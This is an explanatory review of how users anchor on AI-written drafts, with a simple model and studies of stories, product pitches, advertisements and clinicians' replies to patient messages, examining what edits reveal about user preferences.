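# Anchoring on AI drafts and what users' edits reveal about their preferences

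## What an edited draft can show about the person who edited it

Many people who write with artificial intelligence (AI) start from a *draft* produced by a large language model, a program that has learned to compose text from a vast body of writing. The draft might be an email, a summary or a clinical note, and the user accepts, edits or discards it. When the user edits it, the software has both versions, and the difference between them seems to show what the user wanted without anyone having to ask. Several research groups have built systems, called *preference learners*, that infer a user's wishes from past edits and adjust later drafts to match. How well these systems can work depends on why people change some parts of a draft and leave the rest alone.

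Suppose a user has to email a colleague to say that she will miss Thursday's meeting. If she had written it from scratch, she would have typed two chatty lines. The assistant's draft is a stiff paragraph with "regret to inform" near the top. She deletes the opening, changes "kind regards" to "thanks", leaves the middle unchanged and sends the email.

The edit is decent evidence that she wanted something less formal than the draft, but poor evidence of how much less formal. The email she sent is still a good deal more formal than the one she would have written alone, and there are several possible reasons for that.

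She may have wanted her chatty lines all along but stopped editing because the result was good enough and she had other emails to write. This is *partial editing*, which means stopping before the text matches what the user wants, usually to save effort. Or reading the draft may have changed her idea of how this email should sound, so that she sent exactly what she wanted at that moment but would go back to being chatty without a draft on the screen. This is *anchoring*, in which the draft influences the user's judgement while it is in view. Or the change may last, so that next week she writes to colleagues more formally with no assistant open. This is a *lasting preference shift*. Her *prior preference* is what she would have written without seeing any draft. Partial editing, anchoring and a lasting preference shift can all occur in the same email.

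Most research on preference learners has assumed a simpler link between edits and preferences. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) assume that the user has one hidden preference in each round of work and that it drives every edit. They define *edit cost* as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. They allow that preferences can change over time and that people may edit in ways that don't fit their own preferences. However, their test user was another language model, which edited towards a preference the researchers had written for it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) assumes that users edit because a draft is deficient, and that more edits mean a more deficient draft. In medicine, however, *Actionable Feedback* (2026) has since warned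 against treating every edit a clinician makes as the correct answer for a model to learn.

### From a wheel of fortune to a draft

The idea of anchoring comes from experiments with numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. People who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people who started from 65 gave 45. Paying for accuracy did not shrink the gap. People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave 512. Presumably they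 multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust away from the starting number and stop too soon. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, describes a rival account, in which people look for reasons the number might be right and what they find influences their estimate. The difference matters for interpreting the email. Under the first account, an anchored person is like someone who quits partway, while under the second, the anchor has changed what they think the answer is.

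The evidence is split on whether people stay near an anchor because they stop adjusting too early. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjust less when time is penalized and more when errors are penalized, which makes stopping early look like a sensible way to save time. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm that giving people less time to adjust leaves their estimates closer to the anchor. Researchers cannot agree on whether people stop early or think differently even when the answer is a single number, and the question is unlikely to be easier to settle for edited prose.

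An AI draft should generally be a stronger anchor than a number from a spin of a wheel, partly because it is relevant to the task. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations and suggests that the effect is smaller or even absent when the number is random. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, similarly found that anchors had less influence when they carried less information about the right answer. It also found that people under mental load were more easily influenced. A draft written in response to the user's own request carries a lot of information, so although these effect sizes don't transfer to prose, the direction probably does. Some of the draft's influence may also be reasonable, since someone who has never written to a bishop can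 learn from a competent letter to one.

Drafts are also fluent, so no broken sentence makes the reader stop and reconsider. Probably the most important difference is that they are usable. In the wheel experiment, answering 30 took no more work than answering 65, but the user with the email saves work on every sentence she leaves alone. She may therefore edit only part of the draft to save effort, whether or not it has also anchored her, and partial editing and anchoring can produce identical text.

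### The arithmetic of one edit

A small model makes the ambiguity exact. Put formality on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *p* be the prior preference, *d* the draft and *e* the edited text. Suppose that the draft pulls the user's target from *p* to

*t* = *p* + *s*(*d* − *p*),

where *s* is the strength of the pull. At *s* = 0 the draft has no influence, and at *s* = 1 the user comes to want exactly what the draft already is. The user then covers a share *k* of the distance from the draft to the target, with *k* = 1 for someone who finishes the job. That gives *e* − *d* = *k*(*t* − *d*), and because *t* − *d* equals (1 − *s*)(*p* − *d*),

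*e* − *d* = *k*(1 − *s*)(*p* − *d*).

Suppose the user's prior preference for an email is at *p* = 2, the draft is at *d* = 8 and the email she sent is at *e* = 6. Her edit covered 2 of the 6 points between the draft and that preference, so *k*(1 − *s*) = 1/3. Several pairs of values fit this equation. If *k* = 1/3 and *s* = 0, she still wanted a 2 and stopped a third of the way there. If *k* = 1 and *s* = 2/3, her target had moved to 6 and she reached it. If *k* = 2/3 and *s* = 1/2, her target had moved to 5 and she covered two of the three points between the draft and that target.

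All of these cases have the same draft and the same sent email, so no algorithm that has only those two texts can tell the cases apart. The example also makes the problem easier by taking *p* as known. If *p* is unknown, the same edit fits any prior preference from 0 to 6. When *p* = 6, *k* = 1 and *s* = 0, the sent email is what she would have written without the draft. A preference learner assumes this case whenever it treats the final text as her own preference.

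Theory has had a place for *k* for some time. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) treats a system that proposes an answer and a user who returns an improved one, which need not be the best. The feedback is "α-informative" if

*U*(returned) − *U*(proposed) ≥ α [*U*(best) − *U*(proposed)],

where *U* is the user's utility and α lies between 0 and 1. If utility falls in proportion to distance from the target, α is simply a floor on *k*. A learner can therefore get along with users who improve things only partway. But the best answer in that inequality stays where it is whatever the system proposes, so the inequality has no counterpart to *s*.

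How much this matters to the user depends on which explanation is true. Suppose a crude preference learner sets each new draft at the formality of the last edited text. If her preference stays at 2 and *k*(1 − *s*) stays at 1/3, she edits the next draft from 6 to 4.67 and the one after that to 3.78. The drafts gradually approach 2, whether she was stopping early or anchoring afresh each time. But if the first draft permanently moved her preference from 2 to 6, the next draft arrives at 6 and she changes nothing. The lack of edits makes the system look very well personalised, even though the user has only adopted part of the formality of its first draft.

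### What a second draft adds

Suppose the same user gets a draft at *d* = 4 for a comparable email and edits it to 3.33. This draft is 4 points lower than the first and her edited version is 2.67 points lower, so two-thirds of any change in the draft carries through to what she sends, and *k*(1 − *s*) must be 1/3. Substituting this into the equation for the first edit, 6 = 8 + (*p* − 8)/3, gives *p* = 2, which is the formality at which she would leave a draft unchanged. We can therefore recover her prior preference from two edited drafts without asking her to write from scratch.

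They have not recovered *k* or *s*, because the two appear only as a product. A thousand more drafts would give a very precise estimate of that product but would not separate *k* from *s*.

The wheel experiment has the same form. The anchor was 55 points higher in one group than in the other, and the median answer was 20 points higher, so the answer rose by about 0.36 points for each point of increase in the anchor. If that relationship is linear, people with no anchor would have answered around 34.

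Drafts have to be assigned at random, because otherwise *d* can depend on *p*. Suppose two users both have *k*(1 − *s*) = 1/3. One prefers a 2 and gets a draft at 4. The other prefers a 7 and, because her request was worded more formally, gets a draft at 8. They send emails at 3.33 and 7.67. An analyst who assumes they share one preference will find that the edited text's score rises faster than the draft's, and the equation will give a prior preference of 12 on a scale that stops at 10. Logs from a working preference learner are hard to use as evidence for the same reason, because the system is designed to make *d* follow *p*.

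Nobody can approach the same editing task fresh a second time, so an experiment will usually compare groups and report averages. Its estimate of the average prior preference is accurate only if thorough editors and light editors have the same tastes on average.

Separating *k* from *s* requires measuring the user's preference without having her edit the draft, so that keeping the draft's style saves no work. A researcher could, for instance, show her the draft beside versions of the email at several levels of formality and ask which she would like to send, with each choice taking one click. If she picks the 2, the effort of editing was holding her back, whereas if she picks the 6, her target had moved. To test whether that change lasts, the researcher would need to have her write a later email with no draft in front of her.

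| What happened | Email she sends | Version she picks with the draft in view | Email she writes later without a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial editing (*k* = 1/3, *s* = 0) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Anchoring (*k* = 1, *s* = 2/3) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Lasting shift of the whole target (*k* = 1, *s* = 2/3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A mixture (*k* = 2/3, *s* = 1/2) | 6 | 5 | between 2 and 5 |

The later email alone cannot distinguish partial editing from anchoring, because both predict a 2. The choice among versions is also an imperfect test, because the alternatives are themselves anchors.

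### Where the straight line bends

The model assumes a linear response that is the same for every draft. Teovanović's experiment helps check this because he recorded each person's unanchored answer first. He asked 236 students 24 hard general-knowledge questions, then asked the same questions again after a comparison with an anchor set 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent above or below the student's own first answer. For anchors up to 60 percent away, the second answers moved roughly halfway to the anchor, which is close to a linear response. Beyond that the effect levelled off. Upward anchors shifted answers by about 24 percent of the first estimate and downward ones by about 18 percent, probably because the answers had little room to fall.

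*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses the same kind of procedure to score individuals. It divides the shift in a person's answer by the distance from their first answer to the anchor, so 0 means no anchoring and 1 means total anchoring. Where typing a different number takes no effort, *k* is plausibly 1, which would make this score equal to *s*. Both teams had answers outside that 0 to 1 range. Teovanović moved 17.5 percent of his measures to the boundary, and the other procedure dropped about an eighth, so the tidy pattern is partly a result of the cleaning.

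If anchoring on prose works at all like anchoring on numbers, a constant *s* therefore looks tolerable for moderate drafts but wrong for distant ones. Suppose the user finishes every edit, and *s* is 2/3 for the draft at 4 but only 1/2 for the draft at 8. She sends emails at 3.33 and 5. The two-draft calculation, which assumes a constant *s*, then puts her prior preference at about 2.9 when it is really 2. A third draft between those two would at least show whether the points lie on a line.

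A constant *k* is, if anything, harder to believe. People probably leave a draft untouched when it is close enough and start over when it is hopeless. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the second. Participants edited machine-written audio descriptions, which narrate on-screen events for blind and low-vision viewers. A professional describer judged that some of the poorer drafts, especially one for a neuroscience lesson, would probably need to be deleted entirely. The neuroscience video accounted for 423 of the 664 deletions that participants made in the poorer drafts.

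Some edits have nothing to do with taste. In an experiment reported in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), participants said they corrected facts in about 31 percent of the drafts they edited. Changing Thursday to Friday, for example, shows that the draft had the wrong day. A single formality scale can't represent that correction, and a preference learner that counts changed words will treat it like any other edit.

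### Comparisons a study can make

Unaided writing shows *p* most directly. Baumler and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, and write similar texts unaided. They measured style with a model trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they stayed closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing. Participants nonetheless rated the edited texts as no less representative of themselves than their unaided writing.

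Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have missed the remaining traces or accepted the text as "close enough", or that the measure picks up features writers don't care about. Equal ratings are weak evidence against deliberate partial editing, since someone who knows she stopped early would presumably rate the result lower. The unaided texts also came from different writing tasks, so they are an imperfect guide to what each person would have written in place of the draft.

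An experiment can compare one group that writes with AI to another that writes without it, so that no one has to write under both conditions. Jo and Raghavan (2026) did this in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* and also varied what participants earned a bonus for. They point out that participants without proper incentives may take the first suggestion just to finish quickly. An experiment with flat pay can therefore produce a low *k* that would not appear in a letter the writer cared about.

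Fewer studies vary the draft. In the audio-description study, 30 novices each described one video from scratch and edited four drafts, two generated from a bare prompt and two from a prompt with professional guidelines, with the assignments rotated across groups. They made 11.3 deletions per session on the bare drafts and 1.1 on the guided ones, and Do and colleagues report that existing wording could anchor the edits. The same people edited the two kinds of draft very differently, which is a reason not to treat the amount of editing as a trait of the person. But the two kinds differed in length, timing and accuracy. Estimating *k*(1 − *s*) would take drafts that differ in only one respect, such as formality.

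Surveying people before and after they edit a draft can show whether their stated views have changed, and studies of biased autocomplete use attitude surveys after writing for this purpose. But asking beforehand may lead people to construct a preference on the spot and then feel bound by it. Answers can also shift by chance. Tversky and Kahneman described flight instructors who thought that praising good landings made the next ones worse, when an exceptional performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one regardless. Similarly, a user whose first email happened to be unusually chatty will tend to write the next one more formally, whether or not they see a draft. A control group that answers twice without seeing a draft in between can account for this shift.

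Measuring later unaided writing works best when drafts are assigned at random. Researchers can give one group drafts at 8 and another drafts at 4, take the drafts away, and have everyone write a fresh email a week later. In our example, with *p* = 2 and *s* = 2/3, the groups will average 6 and 3.33 if the whole shift lasts, and both will average 2 if none of it does. Researchers don't need to survey people beforehand or guess what they wanted at the start, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average except for the drafts they saw.

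## Stories, product pitches and advertisements written from AI drafts

An experiment can also randomly assign people different reasons for writing, as Jo and Raghavan did in two preregistered trials, whose design and main tests they fixed in advance. In one trial, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a 100- to 125-word pitch for a digital camera. Half of the writers in each trial had an AI assistant beside the text editor, and half had none. Separately, half expected a bonus for originality and half expected one for technical quality. This gave four groups of 50 for the stories and four groups of 100 for the pitches.

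Participants used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in an ordinary chat window. They had to prompt it at least once but could ignore its responses. Story writers spent up to five minutes on an outline without AI and then had 20 minutes to write. Pitch writers had nine minutes and a list of specifications, such as 5× optical zoom. The software saved each text every five seconds and also saved the whole conversation.

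The two bonuses differed in what they rewarded and in whether writers had to compete for them. Story writers in the originality group read that they were in a competition with thousands of entries and that only the top-ranked stories would earn a bonus. Those in the quality group imagined a first assignment in a writing class, where everyone who met the standard would earn the bonus. Everyone actually received the same flat bonus, $1 for a story and 50 cents for a pitch, but they learned this only after they finished writing.

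Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91 percent in the story trial and 83 percent in the pitch trial). Story writers often asked for changes afterward, and editing requests made up 38 percent of all their prompts. The share was only 7 percent for pitch writers, perhaps because such a short text leaves little to rephrase.

### How alike the texts were

Homogenisation is a property of a group of texts, so no single story can show it. To measure it, Jo and Raghavan ran every text through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They then compared pairs of texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each participant's score is the average similarity between her text and every other text in her group:

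*Y*ᵢ = [1 / (*n* − 1)] × Σ *S*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ), summed over every *j* other than *i*,

where *n* is the size of the group, *X*ᵢ is the text by participant *i* and *S* is the similarity of two texts. The mean of these scores is the group's *average pairwise similarity*.

Suppose pitches A and B both open with a family on a beach and have a similarity of 0.8, while pitch C is aimed at birdwatchers and has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them. Each pitch's score is its average similarity to the other two, so A and B score 0.65, C scores 0.5, and the group average is 0.6. If B's writer swaps the beach for a night market and B's similarity to A falls to 0.5, the group average also falls to 0.5. A's score drops too, although A's writer changed nothing. Because the scores depend on each other, an ordinary significance test would overstate how certain the result is. Jo and Raghavan instead estimated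 the uncertainty by leaving out one participant at a time and recomputing.

Nobody knows which embedding model captures diversity best, so the study used seven. Across two bonuses and two trials, this produced 28 comparisons between AI-assisted and unaided texts. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of them, including 12 of the 14 comparisons in the quality-bonus groups and 7 of the 14 in the originality-bonus groups. These comparisons are not independent evidence, because the seven models were all applied to the same texts. But the tests were preregistered, and the overall direction is clear.

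The assistant's first drafts were on average 43 percent more alike than the final texts on the embedding measures, so participants had evidently removed much of the sameness. This comparison was not preregistered. Many of the assistant's story drafts began with "I woke up in", or with the narrator's name and temperament.

The 43 percent is hard to interpret alone, because unrelated texts rarely have a similarity of 0 and each embedding model has its own baseline. A second calculation takes unaided writing as the zero point:

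share of extra similarity that survives = (final texts − unaided texts) / (first drafts − unaided texts),

where each term is an average pairwise similarity. A result of 1 means that editing removed none of the extra similarity, and 0 means that the final texts are as varied as unaided ones. These are the figures for one widely used embedding model:

| | Stories, originality bonus | Stories, quality bonus | Pitches, originality bonus | Pitches, quality bonus |
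|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts minus unaided texts | 0.221 | 0.196 | 0.157 | 0.173 |
| Final texts minus unaided texts | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| Share that survives | 20% | 32% | 19% | 68% |

The margin of error on each percentage is around 20 points, so the two pitch columns are clearly different but the two story columns are not. On the six embedding models with both figures for the pitches, roughly 15 to 30 percent of the extra similarity remained in the originality group, compared with roughly 40 to 70 percent in the quality group.

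On measures that count shared words and phrases, the finished AI-assisted stories were no more alike than the unaided ones, but several of the embedding measures still showed a gap. Jo and Raghavan think that people changed the wording but left more of the narrative structure and style in place. If so, edit cost can mislead even when people don't stop editing early. Someone who rewords every sentence of an "I woke up" story has a large edit cost but is still telling the model's story. A preference learner might well respond to the heavy editing by changing the plot next time, when it was the phrasing she disliked.

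Jo and Raghavan cite two earlier studies that found homogenisation. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found it when people used AI for story ideas, and Padmakumar and He (2024) found it when AI completed people's text. The 2026 trials also found it, but they suggest that its size depends on what writers are trying to achieve and probably on how freely they can revise. The evidence about revising comes from comparing different studies.

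### How much of the draft stayed

The *retained share* is the fraction of the final text that comes from the model's output. Jo and Raghavan call it adoption and calculate it from *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. An n-gram in the final text counts as the model's if it appears anywhere in the model's output, unless it was already in the prompt that produced the output, because then the participant wrote it first. The retained share is the number of n-grams that count as the model's, divided by the total number in the final text.

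Suppose the assistant writes "this camera fits in any bag" and the participant changes it to "this camera fits in any coat pocket". With *n* = 3, the edited line has five n-grams:

- this camera fits
- camera fits in
- fits in any
- in any coat
- any coat pocket

The top three are in the draft, so the retained share is 3/5, or 0.6. If her prompt had asked for a line saying the camera "fits in any bag", "fits in any" would count as hers and the share would be 0.4.

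The retained share depends heavily on *n*, the number of words in a run. A 30-word passage copied from the model contains 21 runs of ten words, and changing one word in the middle breaks ten of them, so the retained share falls to 11/21, about 52 percent. With runs of three words, it would fall only to 25/28, about 89 percent. Jo and Raghavan used ten-word runs for the stories and three-word runs for the much shorter pitches, so the levels are not comparable across the two trials. Within each trial, different run lengths gave highly correlated results, as did an embedding-based version of the measure, which also catches paraphrase.

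The measure also credits the model with some of the participant's decisions. If she asks the assistant to move the ending to a lighthouse and pastes in the new version, nearly all the words are the model's, even though the lighthouse was her idea. She could have made most of the choices that matter in a story with a retained share of 0.9.

In both trials, most people kept either a great deal of the model's text or very little of it, so an average describes few of them. This is a problem for any preference learner that tries to correct for the draft's influence with a single number. Suppose users cover, on average, half the distance from the draft to their prior preference (in the terms of the earlier model, *k*(1 − *s*) averages 1/2), and the learner doubles every edit to compensate. Two users who would each have written an email at 2 on the formality scale get a draft at 8. One rewrites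 it completely and sends a 2, so the learner infers that she wants a −4. The other makes a few small changes and sends a 7.4, so the learner infers a 6.8. The trials measured retained words rather than distance on a formality scale, so the real numbers may not split this neatly, but a correction fitted to each user would be much safer than one fitted to the average.

Jo and Raghavan's findings about how much of the model's text participants kept are all exploratory. Participants chose how much to keep, so differences between those who kept more and those who kept less may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Stories by participants who kept less were generally about as varied as unaided stories, while stories by those who kept more were more alike. The two groups were less distinct for the pitches, because participants typically kept so much that many in the lower half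 had still kept a lot of the model's text.

In the story trial, light keepers still used the assistant, sending it just under three prompts on average and spending about three minutes writing them. They were more likely than heavy keepers to request a full draft, but then made far fewer attempts to get something better. Some said that the draft had wandered off the point or sounded computer-generated. One, a novelist, objected to any use of AI in creative writing, and another ignored the assistant because using it "was too easy". A preference learner would record much the same event in all of these cases, a draft that the user requested and then mostly threw away, even though only the complaints about the draft itself would help it write a better one.

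People with more experience of using AI for writing kept more of its text. In the story trial, heavy keepers rated their experience at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, and light keepers rated theirs at 1.26. In the pitch trial, the ratings were 2.14 and 1.68. Heavy keepers' prompts were no more sophisticated than anyone else's. Jo and Raghavan suggest that familiarity leads to trust. Another possible explanation is that people who like the way these models write use them more often. Either explanation is a problem for systems that learn preferences from edits, because experienced users presumably supply most of the editing logs, and their edits may show the least about what they would have written alone.

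### What the bonus changed

The median retained share for the pitches was 0.67 in the originality group and 0.87 in the quality group. The stories shifted in the same direction.

The bonus seems to have acted mainly on what people did with a draft once they had it. Because they wrote their own prompts, people in the originality group could have started with more varied drafts, but the data mostly rule this out. First drafts differed significantly between the two groups in only one of 14 comparisons, which covered seven embedding models in each of the two trials. The final pitches differed on six of the seven models, in a preregistered test. In the story trial, the difference in the final texts was not significant, but the groups began to separate after about 12 minutes, around the time that people moved from requesting drafts to editing them.

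The bonus could have changed what people wanted to write in the first place, rather than how they treated the draft. Someone trying to stand out among thousands of entries has a different text in mind from someone trying to get an A. If the bonus did change what people wanted, their larger edits would accurately reflect a new preference.

The unaided groups provide a partial check because they were offered the same bonuses but never saw a draft. On the embedding model in the table above, the originality bonus lowered the average pairwise similarity of AI-assisted pitches by 0.082 but barely changed that of unaided pitches. The bonus had a larger effect with AI than without it on six of the seven embedding models, and the difference was significant on three of them. This test was exploratory, and it found no significant difference in the smaller story trial.

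Unaided pitches did become more varied on three of the seven models, the three that Jo and Raghavan say capture, or may capture, style. So the originality bonus may have changed the style people wanted to write in, with or without AI, and affected content mostly by changing how they handled the drafts. A pattern in seven correlated measures is limited evidence for this, but it fits the numbers better than either explanation alone.

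Some of the gap in retained share may also come from the task. The quality rubric for the pitches rewarded accurate product information, which gave people a reason to repeat the specifications word for word. If the assistant's draft also listed "5x optical zoom", a participant who took the phrase from the specification sheet would seem to have copied it from the draft. The similarity comparisons can correct for this because unaided writers in the quality group had the same rubric. Retained share has no such baseline because unaided writers had no draft to retain.

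Even so, the amount people edit clearly depends on what they stand to gain. Random assignment made the groups in the two trials alike on average, and their starting drafts were about equally varied. The participants did not all edit the same draft, however, and because the trials compared different people, they don't show any one writer changing her habits. A preference learner given only the edits would infer that the model's prose suited the quality group much better than the originality group, when the groups differed only in their instructions and bonus. One person's editing probably varies in the same way over an ordinary week. She might leave the draft of a routine status update almost untouched and thoroughly rewrite a job application, and it would be a mistake to read the status update as approval of the model's style.

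People who left the draft alone were not necessarily being lazy. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, scored the texts for technical quality using the rubrics that the quality group had seen, and texts written with AI scored higher under both bonuses. Someone who expected to earn money for clear, well-organised prose therefore had good reason to keep the AI's draft. Story writers with the assistant spent an average of 18.6 minutes writing, compared with 20.6 for those without it, so few of them can have simply pasted in a draft and left.

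The originality groups' texts were slightly lower in technical quality, which could by itself explain why they were more varied. To check this, Jo and Raghavan compared AI-assisted texts that had received the same score. Pitches from the originality group were still more varied at every score from 5 to 8 out of 8. Stories from the originality group were more varied at scores of 5 and 7, the two most common. A human annotator who scored 40 of the stories mostly agreed with the model's scores.

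Prompting effort was a poor predictor of how varied the texts were. In the story trial, the originality group spent up to 50 percent more time writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. In the pitch trial, the originality group put barely more effort into prompting than the quality group but produced much more varied texts. This suggests that most of the variety came from people's own edits rather than better prompts.

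Asking people how they felt about the text would not have helped much either. Even those who kept most of the draft talked about giving it their own voice and felt ownership of the result, much like the participants in Baumler and colleagues' experiment, who found their edited texts as representative as those they wrote unaided. Most participants also said the first draft had disappointed them. They usually asked for another and adjusted it, so people can keep a large share of a draft after being quite dissatisfied with an earlier one.

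### Drafting an advertisement or commenting on one

Everyone with AI in those trials could ask for a draft. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared drafting with feedback. They had experts and non-experts write advertisements without AI, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that composed the ad, or with one as a "sounding board" that commented on an ad the participant had written. They measured quality by the number of clicks the ads got on major social media platforms.

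The sounding board helped non-experts write better ads and closed their gap with the experts. The ghostwriter gave no significant benefit, and experts who used it did worse than experts who worked without AI.

Chen and Chan analysed the texts and attributed the weaker ads to anchoring. According to *Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026), which describes their evidence in more detail, ghostwritten ads were closer to one another in meaning than the ads in any other condition, and participants who started from a ghostwritten draft revised less. On this account, the draft led experts towards generic copy that they would not have produced themselves.

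Clicks measure how well the ads worked, which similarity scores and retained shares do not. If experts had kept the model's copy because it was better than their own, their ads should have done at least as well as those of experts working alone, but they did worse. So experts were wrong to keep at least some of that copy if the aim was an effective ad, and a preference learner that treated their ads as a record of expert taste would have learned to write weaker ads.

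The evidence is less clear about why experts left the AI draft's wording in place. The "anchoring effect" in Chen and Chan could be either partial editing or anchoring in the narrower sense, because partial editing would also produce less revision and greater similarity. Having experts choose between finished ads, without editing them, would have helped to separate the two.

Experts may also have been hurt more because their own ads would have been better than the model's drafts. If a non-expert would have written an ad about as good as the draft, staying close to it doesn't make her ad worse, which is consistent with the lack of any significant effect on non-experts. An expert who stays equally close ends up with a worse ad than she would have written alone, so anchoring could be just as strong in both groups and harm only the experts.

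Convergence was not always harmful. Non-experts who used the sounding board wrote ads closer in content to the experts' ads, and those ads got more clicks. This looks more like learning than homogenisation, though it could fit the definition of homogenisation because texts by different people became more alike.

The order of writing also affects how well preferences can be inferred. With a sounding board, the user writes first, so the software can save her text before the model contributes anything. That version is close to a direct record of her prior preference, and comparing it to the final text shows what she changed after reading the comments. With a ghostwriter, no such version exists, so the system has to infer her prior preference from her edits. A writing tool could get better evidence by occasionally asking for the user's rough attempt before offering help, although many people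 use these tools to avoid writing one.

The click results also depend on the models used at the time. Kalman and Wan warn that studies from this period are snapshots of systems that were changing quickly. A current model might well draft ads that beat most experts' ads, in which case keeping the draft would no longer reduce clicks. But better drafts would not make people revise more, and would probably make them revise less.

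### Suggestions that leave work to the writer

The form of a suggestion can change how much of it writers keep, even when their preferences are the same. In *Ai.llude*, a 2024 study of creative writing, writers kept 60 percent of the suggestions when the text was fluent and 16 percent when it was deliberately unfinished. A preference-learning system that counts kept suggestions as approval would record approval almost four times as often for the fluent text as for the unfinished text.

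Part of that difference is unavoidable, because an unfinished line needs some repair before anyone can use it. A writer who completes a broken sentence is not necessarily rejecting its idea. Keeping a fluent suggestion, on the other hand, takes no work, so it shows very little about how much the writer wanted it. An unfinished suggestion makes the writer add something, which may be closer to their own wording. The models in the 2024 study are old by now, and the exact percentages would probably be different today.

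A tool can also leave the writer's text in place and comment on it. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes an interface that does this. "Anchoring" has an unrelated meaning here, which is attaching each comment to the passage it is about. In an experiment with essays that compared the interface with an ordinary chat window, writers received an average of 14.5 comments per task, each about 29 words long.

With the attached comments, participants pasted in significantly fewer words and made smaller, more local revisions. One participant said that with the chat window they had "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" after reading it over. The percentage of the document that changed did not differ significantly between the two interfaces, although the experiment was small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Together, these results are a good reason to record where new words come from.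 A writer who retypes a fifth of her essay in response to comments adds a good deal of her own phrasing, while one who replaces a fifth by pasting in the model's version adds very little, even though the measured amount of editing is the same.

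## AI-drafted replies to patients and the edits clinicians make

Clinicians have little time to revise AI-drafted replies, and a mistake they miss can harm a patient. A patient sends a message through a portal, the website or app attached to their medical record, perhaps to ask about a test result or a refill. A language model drafts a reply using the message and parts of the record. The clinician sees the message and the draft, decides whether to start from the draft or a blank page, and can edit the reply freely before sending it.

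The number of messages patients write to their providers rose by 153 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. A clinician with a full inbox has good reason to accept a draft that looks good enough, so one might expect clinicians to send most drafts almost unchanged.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

In field studies, clinicians mostly did not use the AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in working record systems. Average use in the pilots that reported it was no higher than 20 percent. English and colleagues, for example, found that clinicians used 12 percent of about 21,000 drafts. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, use was 17.5 percent at first and 35.8 percent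 in a follow-up that added nurses, but only 2.6 percent of the drafts were sent with little or no editing.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger review from the same research group, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It also reports low use and a near-universal need for edits. The two reviews share many studies, so their findings are only partly independent.

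Use looks higher in a Dutch hospital, where Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues followed 100 clinicians for 16 weeks (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 2025). The clinicians started 529 of their 919 replies (58 percent) from the draft and the rest from a blank page. But only 227 of those 529, about a quarter of all replies, matched the draft by at least 10 percent on the study's main measure of word overlap. Pilots usually measure use by which button the clinician pressed, so their figures can overstate how much of the model's text patients receive.

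In many of the other 302 replies, clinicians probably kept more of the draft than the 10 percent cutoff implies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some of these replies came from clinicians who had pressed the wrong button and then deleted nearly everything. But on a second measure of overlap, the 302 replies typically matched the draft by 58 percent, compared with 16 percent for replies started from a blank page. The study also reports a percentage of "words adjusted", but it calculates this from the difference in length, so a clinician who replaced every word without changing the length would score zero.

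Clinicians who stayed above the cutoff kept most of the draft, with a typical overlap of 86 percent on the second measure. The story and pitch writers in Jo and Raghavan's trials also tended to keep either a lot of the model's text or very little. So clinicians can be selective about which drafts they use and still change little in the ones they keep.

### Longer replies and little time saved

Every study in Hu and colleagues' review that compared lengths found the model's text considerably longer than what clinicians wrote. Some clinicians shortened the drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a physician who turned a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain into a 59-word reply. In the Dutch hospital, replies that kept a substantial part of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies started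 from a blank page. The two groups of replies answered different messages, so some of the gap may come from questions that needed longer answers.

The Dutch timings help explain why drafts don't save much work. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started blank. But those who kept the draft also took longer to begin, at 53 seconds compared with 34. Total time was about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds.

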